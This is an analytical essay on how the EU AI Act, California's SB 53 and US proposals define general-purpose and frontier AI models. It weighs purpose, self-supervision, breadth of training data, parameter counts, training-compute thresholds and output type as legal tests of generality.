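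An owner can put a general model behind a booking assistant that answers only questions about flights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, while a system also includes the interface and other components, so the assistant is a narrow system containing a general model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues instead lean towards counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. By that measure, even a model with trillions of parameters is specialised if its interface offers only one service. This suits their argument for specialised products, but it works less well for a law about catastrophic risk, because the owner can quickly change the interface and anyone who steals the parameters gets the whole model. Article 3(63) deals with this case by defining the model regardless of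 how the provider places it on the market.

A capability test can easily end up depending on purpose again, as a recent proposal shows. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Under the bill, a frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing serious harm if it operated without meaningful human control. The bill assesses a model's range by what it can do, "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning", but the next sentence exempts a model "designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task" in a constrained environment. The translation model could qualify for this exemption if its developer used it only to translate, even though it can write code and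 answer medical questions. The booking assistant is less likely to qualify, because its developer originally built a general chatbot. The exemption would also cover a narrow toxin-design model if its environment was constrained enough.

### What a developer knows before training

A test based on purpose has a practical advantage because a developer knows a model's purpose before spending any money, and can work out on the first day of a project whether the law will apply and what it has to prepare. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, written after the veto of SB 1047, finds the same advantage in training compute but not in capabilities, which developers generally can't measure until the model exists. A law based on capabilities can still regulate a model between the end of training and its release, but it can't easily regulate the training itself.

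The paper argues that a capability test would be more accurate than a compute test. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and each step can move the rule away from what the legislature wanted, particularly once companies start adjusting to the measure. A definition that refers to capability directly removes one of these steps and should last longer as training methods improve. The paper also warns that capabilities are far harder to measure than compute, especially when the question is how many different things a model can do.

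The paper does not discuss a provider's purpose or a developer's design as elements of a definition. The closest element it discusses is the context in which people use a model, which it concludes is usually too weak an indicator of risk to support a definition by itself. According to the paper, frontier models are expected to have applications that nobody can readily predict before development, and perhaps not immediately afterwards. If that is right, purpose would be a poor guide, because a developer's honest account of its plans may not match what the model can do.

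A company's account of its model's purpose may also be dishonest, or at least convenient. A company that wants to avoid publishing a transparency report can easily call its model a coding tool or a research instrument. The need to advertise limits this to some extent, because a company that sells a general model usually wants customers to know how much it can do, and its advertisements would contradict its legal position. The limit is weakest for models used only internally, which have no advertisements to compare.

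Under a capability test, a developer that never looks for unexpected abilities can truthfully say that it knows of none. Adams notes that firms might fail to test their models adequately before release, whether to avoid regulation or for other reasons. A claim of ignorance is harder to sustain than a convenient description of the model, because anyone with access can try the model on other tasks after release.

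Timing explains part of the difference between EU and California law. The EU's basic duties apply mainly when a provider places a model on the market, and by then the provider can find out what the model does. California's definition of a frontier developer applies from the start of training, so it needs conditions that a company can assess in advance. Design, judged by the data and the training method, is a reasonable compromise because the developer knows it beforehand and the records of it are harder to rewrite than a product description.

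A definition can also deal with timing by asking what a developer should expect. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model below that figure if its developer used enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to match a 2024 model above the figure on benchmarks of general performance. The legislature removed this clause after objections to the bill as a whole and later added the cost condition. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, this reversed the direction of the second criterion, because the clause had brought in capable models trained with little compute, while the cost condition excluded models trained with a lot of compute at low cost. A generality test could likewise cover any model that its developer should reasonably expect to do many tasks. That would include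 the translation model if the developer could have foreseen its other abilities, and it would give developers less room to describe a model in whatever way suits them.

The paper also considers definitions based on how well regulators understand a model. It compares them with American chemicals law, which treats a substance as new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. This approach is the closest legal parallel to Parliament's reason for excluding narrow models, and it suggests that generality may be a proxy for unpredictability. If so, the law should cover a poorly understood narrow model and might eventually stop covering a familiar chatbot. The paper concedes that such a definition would be hard to apply.

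The best test may depend on the duty. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI, argue in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that AI policies with different targets need different criteria for inclusion. On that view, a legislature could use design to decide who must plan for risks during training, and capability to decide who must report on a finished model. None of the state laws does this. SB 53 uses one definition of a foundation model for every duty, from the start of training to incident reporting.

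A more radical answer is to stop classifying models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. A company's description of one model as narrow would then matter much less, because the rules would apply to the company. But the legislature would still have to define which companies develop the most powerful models, and decide whether they include one whose only large model forecasts the weather.

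## Broad training data and self-supervision as signs of generality

Legislators have used a developer's choices of data and training method, both made before training starts, as evidence of generality. Their definitions require "broad" data or mention self-supervision. How much can be inferred about a finished model from these choices depends on how training turns data into abilities.

### How a model learns from gaps in text

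Many narrow models learn from examples that people have labelled. For the number-plate reader, somebody has to type out the characters in each photograph. Self-supervision needs no such labels. Take the sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on top of a mountain". The training software hides the word "mountain" and goes through these steps:

1. The model takes in the remaining words and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one. Early in training, it might give "mountain" a probability of 0.001.
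2. The software looks up the hidden word and calculates an error, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Here the error is −ln(0.001), or about 6.9.
3. The software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, then hides a word in another sentence.

After billions of sentences, the model might give "mountain" a probability of 0.6, for an error of about 0.5. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned by filling gaps at random places in a text. Chatbots learn by predicting the next word, so the gap always comes at the end. Developers call this first stage of training "pretraining".

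Filling gaps in varied text takes varied knowledge. Completing "The capital of Peru is ___" takes geography, completing "17 + 26 = ___" takes arithmetic, and filling a gap in a French phrasebook takes some ability to translate. The model uses the same parameters for all of these, so training favours patterns that help with many sentences at once. Anyone can then use these abilities by writing the start of a suitable text, because the most likely continuation of "17 + 26 =" is the answer. A model can gain such abilities without the developer planning for them.

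Developers look for variety in training text, as in *The Common Pile*, a collection of openly licensed text. According to its paper, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), pretraining gives models the structure of language and a broad base of world knowledge. More pretraining has also brought new abilities. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining, with the method more or less unchanged.

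The variety of the training text matters as much as the training method. A model trained to fill gaps only in tide tables will learn about tides, however many tables it is trained on.

### The most distinctive feature, with exceptions

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, call self-supervision "perhaps the most distinctive feature" of general-purpose AI. They write that developers build task-specific systems almost exclusively with labelled examples, but train general-purpose models on no specific task beyond the one that self-supervision requires. They attribute a general-purpose model's abilities to the internal representation of words that it builds to fill in missing words. They leave open whether that representation amounts to "meaning", since their argument requires only that models use it for tasks nobody trained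 them to do.

Two footnotes qualify the claim. Some self-supervised systems serve a specific task, and BERT is self-supervised but does not write fluent new text.

These exceptions matter more for frontier laws than their placement in footnotes suggests. The hypothetical weather model learns by predicting the next day's readings, and many biological models learn by predicting hidden parts of a genome or protein. A developer can train a model to repair damaged photographs by hiding part of each picture and having the model fill it in, which is the same task the finished model performs. The European Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose include one built only to fill in missing parts of images, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

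Another reason to expect large narrow models to be self-supervised is that labelling is slow and expensive. A developer that wants to use 10^26 FLOP on a single task will almost certainly need a method that works without it. Self-supervision may distinguish a chatbot from a number-plate reader quite well, but a compute threshold already does that. Among models above the threshold, self-supervision is much less useful for telling general models from narrow ones.

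### How the laws use data and method

Executive Order 14110 required broad data and a model that "generally uses self-supervision", but it did not explain "broad". The *Glossary* from NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, set out the order's terms for the agency's report on AI oversight but did not explain "broad" either.

The order's interim reporting rule instead made narrow training data a reason to regulate a model at a lower level of compute. It set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the threshold for other models (Federal Register, 2023).

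The EU AI Act mentions self-supervision only as an example, after the words "including where", and describes the training data as "large" rather than broad. Read literally, recital 98 would make the weather model general, because it could easily have a billion parameters and learn from a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. The Commission's guidelines avoid this result by basing the test on what a model generates, and they list weather models among the examples outside the rules. They also count broad training data as a further sign of generality in their example of a model that is likely to be general-purpose, which was trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet and elsewhere.

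California's SB 53 requires a "broad data set" but sets no condition on training method. In AGORA's published copy, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) appears only in the rule for counting compute.

California's omission has an advantage, because companies can escape a rule that names a method by changing methods. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology, a way of altering genes directly. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may carry comparable or greater risks. An AI company is unlikely to give up self-supervision to avoid publishing a transparency report, since it would lose the cheapest known way to build a general model. It could more easily change how much of its training uses self-supervision, and developers are already doing that for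 commercial reasons.

### What "broad" could measure

A data set could be broad in volume or in the number of its sources, modalities or subjects. The table applies these measures to the Common Pile and to three invented data sets.

| Data set | Volume | Sources | Modalities | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Common Pile | 8 terabytes | 30 | Text | Many |
| Weather archive | 800 terabytes | Dozens of satellites, balloon networks and buoy networks | Images and measurements | One |
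| Code-only corpus | 8 terabytes | Millions of software projects | Text | One or many |
| Answers from one chatbot | 8 terabytes | One | Text | Many |

The weather archive is broader than the Common Pile on every measure except the number of subjects it covers. If "broad" referred to volume, sources or modalities, the data condition would not exclude weather models from SB 53, and only the other two conditions could. Measuring breadth by subject also fits the condition's purpose, since filling the gaps in a weather archive takes knowledge of the weather and little else.

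Subjects are the hardest of the four to count. The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary template asks for the types of content, the size of each modality within broad ranges, and the kinds of source, including scraped, private and synthetic data. A regulator could judge volume and modalities from such a summary fairly quickly but would get only a rough idea of the subjects.

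Whether a code-only corpus counts as broad depends on how it is described. A developer could say it covers a single subject, programming. A regulator could answer that the programs calculate payrolls, simulate bridges and run hospital appointments, and that they contain many comments in ordinary language. The Commission treats code as text, so a code model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP meets its indicative criterion. In California, the developer has a reasonable argument that the data set is not broad. Excluding the model on that basis would be awkward, because the state's list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks, and a model trained only on code could be good at them.

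Developers of coding models usually avoid the question by building on a general model. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, built its Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor continued pretraining on a large body of code and then applied reinforcement learning. SB 53 does not say who must have done the training on broad data. The natural reading is that the base model's data count, because otherwise any company could make a general model legally narrow by adding a specialised training stage.

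When training data are synthetic, meaning that another model generated them, the number of sources does not show how broad the data are. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning relied heavily on synthetic data for their reasoning training, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. If a company trained a model entirely on one chatbot's answers to questions about law, cookery and chemistry, the data would come from a single source but cover many subjects, and the result could be a capable general model. If the same chatbot wrote ten million insurance claims, the data set would be very narrow.

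### Models that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, and software scores the result and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. A chess system can learn this way by playing against itself, with wins and losses as the scores. It has no hidden words to predict and may need no collected data.

The Commission also gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to play chess or video games, which falls outside its rules. A test based on self-supervision would give the same result, but only because today's game-playing systems are narrow. If a company used reinforcement learning to train one system in thousands of varied simulations, from driving to negotiation, that system might become general without any self-supervision. The EU's definition would cover it, since "including where" allows any training method. Under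 the executive order, coverage would have depended on the meaning of "generally". Under California's definition, it is unclear whether a system that produces its own experience in simulators has been "trained on a broad data set".

Leading chatbots still begin with pretraining on text, but reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of their compute. In 2025 that share was generally small. The Decoder reported that the stage in which developers train models to reason, largely through reinforcement learning, typically used between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so a typical reasoning stage used at most 1% as much. These estimates are loose because some developers include other kinds of fine-tuning in the same stage. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated in May 2025 that reasoning compute had grown about tenfold from OpenAI's o1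 to o3, and that at such a pace it could match the largest runs within about a year.

Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that training the model after pretraining used more compute than pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says "additional training and RL" made up 85% of compute. Reinforcement learning's share is smaller than that, because the additional training includes more pretraining on code. Both are Cursor's claims about its own specialised models, and the proportions may be quite different for a general chatbot.

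At such proportions, the phrase "generally uses self-supervision" is ambiguous. It could mean that models of this kind usually use self-supervision, or that the model in question uses it for most of its training. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and 7 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Self-supervision accounts for only 36% of the total, so on the second reading the model falls outside the definition, even though it may be a better chatbot than one that had only the pretraining. The ambiguity still matters because Stanford's definition of a foundation model also contains the word "generally", and legislators may borrow from it again.

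The share of compute is probably the wrong thing to measure. Wang and colleagues argue that later training steps modify a model that already works, without fundamentally changing its reliance on the internal representation built in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) gives this some support with experiments that divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. With small budgets, the best results came from using nearly all the compute on pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a weak start. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% in a model with 20 million parameters. In larger models, more pretraining could still help more than additional reinforcement learning. All of these models were tiny compared with a commercial chatbot, so the percentages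 may not carry over, but the dependence on a good start is consistent with Wang and colleagues' argument.

### The direction of the errors

A law that treats self-supervision as sufficient evidence of generality covers too much, including weather models, genome models and image-repair tools. Recital 98 comes close to doing this for large models. If a law instead requires self-supervision, it could miss a general model that learned mostly or entirely by trial and error. Covering too much is the larger problem today, because large self-supervised narrow models already exist, while a general model trained without any self-supervision remains hypothetical.

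A test for broad training data is more likely to be under-inclusive if it measures breadth by subject. It can leave out a powerful code-only model, and perhaps a system that learned in simulators and had no data set in the ordinary sense. If the test measures breadth by volume, sources or modalities, it becomes over-inclusive and covers a model trained only on a weather archive.

California therefore lost little by leaving the training method out of its definition, because a self-supervision requirement would not have excluded the weather model. The requirement that data be "broad" can exclude it if regulators and courts take "broad" to refer to subjects. The legislature could remove the doubt by requiring data "on a broad range of subjects", but it would then need to decide whether code counts as a subject.

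## Parameter count and training compute as signs of generality

The variety of a training data set is hard to measure, but a developer knows exactly how many parameters its model has and roughly how many operations went into training it. Recital 98 of the EU AI Act therefore links generality to at least a billion parameters, and Executive Order 14110 required at least tens of billions. The European Commission's indicative criterion instead combines training compute above 10^23 FLOP with a condition on what the model can generate. California's definition of a foundation model has no size condition, and neither do the matching New York and Illinois definitions.

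### What size indicates

Developers can make a small model good at one thing with fairly little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% of the questions correctly in GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63% after specialised fine-tuning.

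Erben and colleagues write that smaller models appear to lack the flexibility across subjects that larger ones have. They cite 2025 research in which reasoning improved across a broader range of tests at around 1.6 billion parameters. This is close to the figure in recital 98, which legislators chose before that research existed.

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, scored language models on a scale where higher numbers mean success at harder tasks. Scores for Meta's Llama models rose from 1.61 with a billion parameters to 3.73 with 405 billion. The gains slowed at large sizes, and a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters outscored a Llama model with 11 billion. Burden and colleagues suggest that a score of about 4 matches what experts and users would call general-purpose. A threshold of a billion parameters would therefore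 include models that fall well short of that standard.

All of this evidence comes from language models. The hypothetical weather model could have a hundred billion parameters and still only forecast the weather. So a very small size is fairly good evidence that a model is narrow, but a large size is poor evidence that it is general.

The gap between the European and American parameter figures probably reflects the different aims of the two texts more than any disagreement about where generality begins. The EU's basic duties are largely documentation, so a low figure does little harm. The executive order was aimed at models that might help someone build a weapon. Its wording was also loose, since "tens of billions" could mean ten billion or twenty.

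### From parameters to operations

Recital 98 requires "a large amount of data" as well as a billion parameters, but it gives no figure for the data. The Commission's AI Office pointed out this gap in its draft guidelines of April 2025, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. Its solution was to combine size and data in one number, training compute. For many large language models, the final guidelines give this approximation:

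training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

For a model with a billion parameters to reach 10^23 FLOP, the number of tokens must be:

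10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or about 17 trillion

At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, that is the length of 125 million novels of 100,000 words each. A model with 20 billion parameters uses the same compute after only 0.83 trillion tokens.

The formula counts a token every time the model trains on it, even if the text is repeated. One language model in the guidelines' annex trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Training that model once on 10 trillion tokens of varied text would give the same result. Compute therefore measures the amount of training but is a weak indicator of its variety.

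A model's total parameter count can also be misleading. Some developers divide a model into parts called experts and send each token through only a few of them. A footnote in the April draft limits the calculation to the parameters active for each token. Suppose a model with 20 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active for each token, is trained on 5 trillion tokens. The model has 20 times as many parameters as recital 98 requires, but its training compute is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the Commission's figure.

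Providers can instead estimate compute from their chips' running time, peak speed and the share of that speed the chips reach. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A provider could get 8 × 10^22 FLOP by one method and 1.1 × 10^23 by the other. The guidelines allow either method, as long as the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

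### The eight models in the annex

The European Commission justifies its figure with estimates for eight unnamed models of "approximately one billion parameters". The table also shows whether each model meets the parameter count in recital 98 and whether it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Parameters | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | At least a billion parameters? | More than 10^23 FLOP? |
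|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | No |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 chip-hours | 10^23 | Yes | Barely: 1.08 × 10^23 before rounding |
| C (language) | 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
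| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| G (language) | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| H (language) | 1 billion | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

Model A has nearly four times as many parameters as recital 98 requires, but it misses the Commission's indicative criterion on compute because its developer trained it on fewer tokens than the others. Model H has about a quarter of Model A's parameters and nearly nine times its training compute, so it meets both thresholds. Model C has fewer parameters than the recital requires but exceeds the Commission's compute threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameter count multiplied by training tokens, so a large amount of data can make up for a small model, whereas the recital sets separate conditions for size and data.

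The provider of a model like A would be unwise to rely on the model not meeting the criterion. If 3.3 trillion tokens is "a large amount of data" and the developer trained the model with self-supervision, recital 98 indicates that the model is general. A court interpreting Article 3(63) would probably give more weight to a recital than to the Commission's guidelines, because the legislators adopted the recitals with the Act.

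Model H's compute figure is uncertain. By the token formula, a model with a billion parameters would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, three times the highest token count the Commission gives for any other language model in the annex. The true figure may be lower if the chips ran at less than the 50% of peak speed that the Commission assumed, or the chip-hours may include work that the formula leaves out.

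Models of other kinds can fall much further below the criterion. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which criticizes rules based on model size and compute, estimates that LVM-3B, a vision model with about three billion parameters, was trained with 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a tenth of the Commission's figure. It estimates 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Google's language model Gemma-7B, which has slightly more than twice as many parameters.

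### From 10^22 to 10^23

The April draft's figure of 10^22 FLOP relied on only four examples. Two of them, the language model with 3.8 billion parameters and the image model, became Models A and B in the final annex. The other two were language models with about a billion parameters each, trained with 2 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

By July the Commission had removed those two models and added six others, all above 10^23. A footnote explained that academic groups, research non-profits or other non-commercial developers had trained the removed models purely for research, and that such models did not represent what the Act should cover. In both versions, exactly one example falls below the chosen threshold.

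The explanation makes sense for estimating what companies typically do, but it has little to do with generality. If a university and a company each trained a billion-parameter model on the same 3 trillion tokens, the two models would be about equally general. Excluding the university's model from the sample raises the figure for everyone, including a company that uses just as little compute.

The revised threshold may also become outdated. The Commission's first revision raised it to 10^23 FLOP, but as algorithms improve, models trained with slightly less compute will tend to become more capable each year. The Commission says it may change its approach as technology and the market evolve.

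Raising the threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP reduced the number of companies that need to check whether their models are covered, though the number is still large. The Stack reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. The draft guidelines also used a third of their lower threshold, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, to decide when a company that modified someone else's model became a provider. The final guidelines instead compare the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model.

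The legal effect of the figure changed too. In the draft, a model that could generate text or images and was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP was presumed general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary. As Orrick points out, the final guidelines no longer mention a presumption and call the test "indicative".

### The circularity objection

Using compute as evidence of generality looks circular, because the generality test exists to correct for compute. If a company spent heavily on training a narrow model, the regulator would cite that spending as a sign that the model is general.

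Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe the Act itself as using training compute to identify models with systemic risk. The guidelines also use compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

Among the largest models, the compute half of the criterion can't separate general models from narrow ones, because they all pass it. A model above 10^25 FLOP was trained with more than a hundred times the compute that the criterion requires, and one above 10^26 with more than a thousand times as much. For these models, the Commission has to rely on the type of output and on its judgement of what the model can do.

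The parameter condition in Executive Order 14110 had the same weakness. By the token formula, a language model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly 46 times the highest token count in the Commission's annex. Nearly every language model above that threshold would have many more parameters than the order required. The weather model could easily meet the condition too. Leaving a size condition out of California's SB 53 probably made very little difference, because the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold already excludes small models.

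The objection is weaker for small models. The AI Act sets no compute threshold for its basic duties, so without the 10^23 figure the developer of every small text generator would have to work out whether its model was competent at a wide range of tasks. With a minimum amount of compute, most of them can skip that assessment, and few general models are left out. The minimum therefore serves as a rough test of competence. Erben and colleagues recommend compute thresholds for a different purpose, identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they warn that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks.

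The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but defends the criterion mainly on practical grounds. Many companies have to assess their own models, so the test must be simple to check. Listing every task that makes a model general is not feasible, but providers can estimate compute fairly easily. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion because it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently.

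The exceptions answer the charge of circularity in principle, because Article 3(63) still decides the outcome. But they bring back the difficult question the criterion was supposed to avoid. FIZ Karlsruhe's *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025), a German research-information institute's reply to the April draft, calls the draft contradictory because it did not define the tasks that make a model general, yet exempted providers who showed that their model had only a narrow use.

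The contradiction matters little for transcription models, since nobody needs a full list of tasks to see that transcription is one task. It is a problem for models between clearly narrow and clearly general ones. The April draft listed both transcription and coding as examples of a narrow set of tasks, but the final guidelines dropped coding.

FIZ Karlsruhe also disputes that compute is easy to check. In its sample of models, parameter counts were usually easy to find, but training token counts were harder. This matters less to a provider, which has its own records, than to a regulator or a competitor. The institute would prefer benchmarks, the standard tests that developers already use to advertise their models. The AI Office's draft called benchmarks "too immature" for this purpose, but the final guidelines say the Commission may consider them in future.

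If compute had to remain a criterion, the institute suggested two thresholds. Models below the lower one would never count as general-purpose, models above the higher one always would, and regulators would weigh other factors for those in between. This would help with borderline chatbots, which the institute mainly had in mind, but it would make the circularity worse for large narrow models. The weather model would exceed the higher threshold, so the law would treat it as general-purpose regardless of what it does. AFME, a European financial industry association, was less critical of the draft, objecting to compute as the sole determinant but accepting 10^22 FLOP as sufficient for the time being.

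Companies can rely on the exceptions for narrow models only if they know about them. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that a model meeting the criterion would be "indicatively considered" general-purpose. *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, which PubAffairs Bruxelles published the day before the duties took effect, instead presents the criterion as the definition, so that any model that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train is general-purpose. That definition would include the transcription model.

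## Output type as a sign of generality

A chatbot and a weather model can be trained with the same amount of compute, so the European Commission's indicative criterion also considers what a model produces. A model meets this second part of the criterion if it can generate language, as text or audio, or generate images or video from text. Developers choose the type of output before training, and anyone with access to the finished model can check it in minutes.

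Output type is not the same as the "generality of output" in California's definition. A text-only chatbot has one type of output, but the text can be a recipe, a tenancy agreement or a mathematical proof. If a law measured generality by counting output types, the chatbot would rank as narrower than a model that turns a photograph of a bird into a recording of its song and a map of its range.

### Why language counts

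The Commission explains in paragraph 19 of the guidelines that models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other modality brings such a wide range of capabilities. For example, to tell a tenant whether she may repaint her kitchen, a chatbot must know something about leases, apply that knowledge to the clause she has pasted in, and explain the answer in words she can follow. A weather model may hold a great deal of knowledge about the atmosphere, but it can express that knowledge only as forecasts.

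The paragraph gives reasoning for this but no measurements, and it claims only that language models are "typically" able to do more. That seems right, if only because people do much of their work in writing.

The Commission acknowledges that image and video models usually have fewer capabilities and uses than language models. It includes them because they can generate many kinds of picture, and so suit many distinct tasks. This follows the emphasis on flexible content generation in recital 99 of the Act. Much of that flexibility comes from the text prompt, because a user can type a request for anything, which is a good reason for the criterion to specify "text-to-image" and "text-to-video". The recital also covers audio without limiting it to speech. The criterion requires audio to be speech, so a model that generates only birdsong does not meet it.

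Summaries leave out some of these details. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the condition as the ability to generate language, images or audio, which would include the birdsong model. It also dates the guidelines, probably by mistake, to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, as if the Commission had issued a new version. The official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the date as 18 July 2025, exactly a year before the later date. Mayer Brown also describes the same compute figure as the 2025 text, and the Commission's policy page for providers, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, announces no revision.

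### Eight expensive models outside the rules

The guidelines give eight examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute threshold, that are not general-purpose. Two of them generate none of the listed outputs. The other six meet both the compute and output parts of the criterion, and the Commission excludes them only under paragraph 20, which covers models that meet the criterion but "exceptionally" lack significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

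| What the developer trained the model to do | Listed output, according to the Commission | Meets the criterion? | Ground for exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess or video games | None | No | Output; narrow ability confirms it |
| Model weather patterns or physical systems | None | No | Output; narrow ability confirms it |
| Transcribe speech | Text | Yes | Narrow ability only |
| Generate speech from text | Speech | Yes | Narrow ability only |
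| Increase the resolution of images | Images | Yes | Narrow ability only |
| Fill in damaged or missing parts of images | Images | Yes | Narrow ability only |
| Generate music from prompts that include lyrics | Speech, in the form of sung lyrics | Yes | Narrow ability only |
| Generate sound effects | Speech of low quality | Yes | Narrow ability only |

For the last six, the exclusion depends on what the model can do, whatever the developer trained it for. In each case, the Commission writes that the model is not general-purpose "if" it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. A transcription model that turned out to be good at summarising meetings and answering questions about them would no longer be excluded.

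"Exceptionally" is a strange word for these cases, because transcription, speech synthesis and image enhancement are whole product categories. A company that makes large speech models would normally fall outside the rules through this exception.

Three of the six examples generate words that somebody else chose. The transcription model writes down what a speaker said, the speech model reads out the text it receives, and the music model sings the user's lyrics. None of them therefore uses language to reason or to pass on knowledge in the way paragraph 19 describes. A criterion that covered only models that produce their own wording would leave these three out without needing an exception, but it would be harder to apply. A translation model produces new wording for someone else's meaning, and some transcription software corrects the speaker's grammar.

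The sound-effects example is the only one in which the Commission mentions quality. That model's speech is too poor to stay consistent over a brief conversation, but the Commission still treats the model as generating language. The output part of the criterion therefore sets no minimum quality, and competence matters only under paragraph 20.

The two image examples don't fit the wording of the Commission's own criterion, which specifies text-to-image generation. Models that upscale pictures or repair damaged photographs take in an image and return an improved one, with no text involved. The Commission nevertheless says that both meet the criterion because they "can generate images". Either reading gives the same result for these two models, since both are narrow. The result could differ for a photo editor that works only from example pictures and can restyle a room, age a face or turn a sketch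 into a realistic scene. Its provider could start from the position that the model is not general-purpose under the criterion's wording, but would need the exception under the reasoning in the examples.

How much this starting point matters depends on the criterion's legal effect. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the compute and output conditions together create a rebuttable presumption, but Orrick pointed out that the final guidelines no longer use the word "presumption". If there is a presumption, the provider of a large transcription model has to prove that the model is narrow. If the criterion is only an indication, the provider's position is somewhat better, because the Commission accepts that it must still assess each case. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

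### Code, chemical formulas and robot actions

Suppose three companies each train a model with 10^24 FLOP. The first model writes only computer code, the second designs molecules and outputs their chemical formulas as strings of characters, and the third controls a robot's arms.

The code model meets the criterion because the Commission counts code as text. Its provider could still rely on paragraph 20, but would have to show that coding is a narrow set of tasks, and none of the Commission's eight excluded examples is a coding model. Much of what paragraph 19 says about language also applies to code. A user could ask for a program that prints the boiling point of acetone, and the model would need to have learned the figure. A program that chooses the cheapest of four mortgages would require some reasoning about interest. The paragraph 20 exception would suit a model that only converts programs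 from one programming language to another, because it restates what the user supplied, as the transcription model does.

The chemical model is harder to classify. Chemists often write molecules as text, and in one common notation, called SMILES, ethanol is CCO. The Commission's explanation of the criterion does not mention chemical notation. The better argument is that these strings don't meet the criterion, because it requires language, with text as one of its forms, and SMILES can only communicate molecules. A regulator could still argue that a model that outputs the strings generates text, or even that they are a kind of code.

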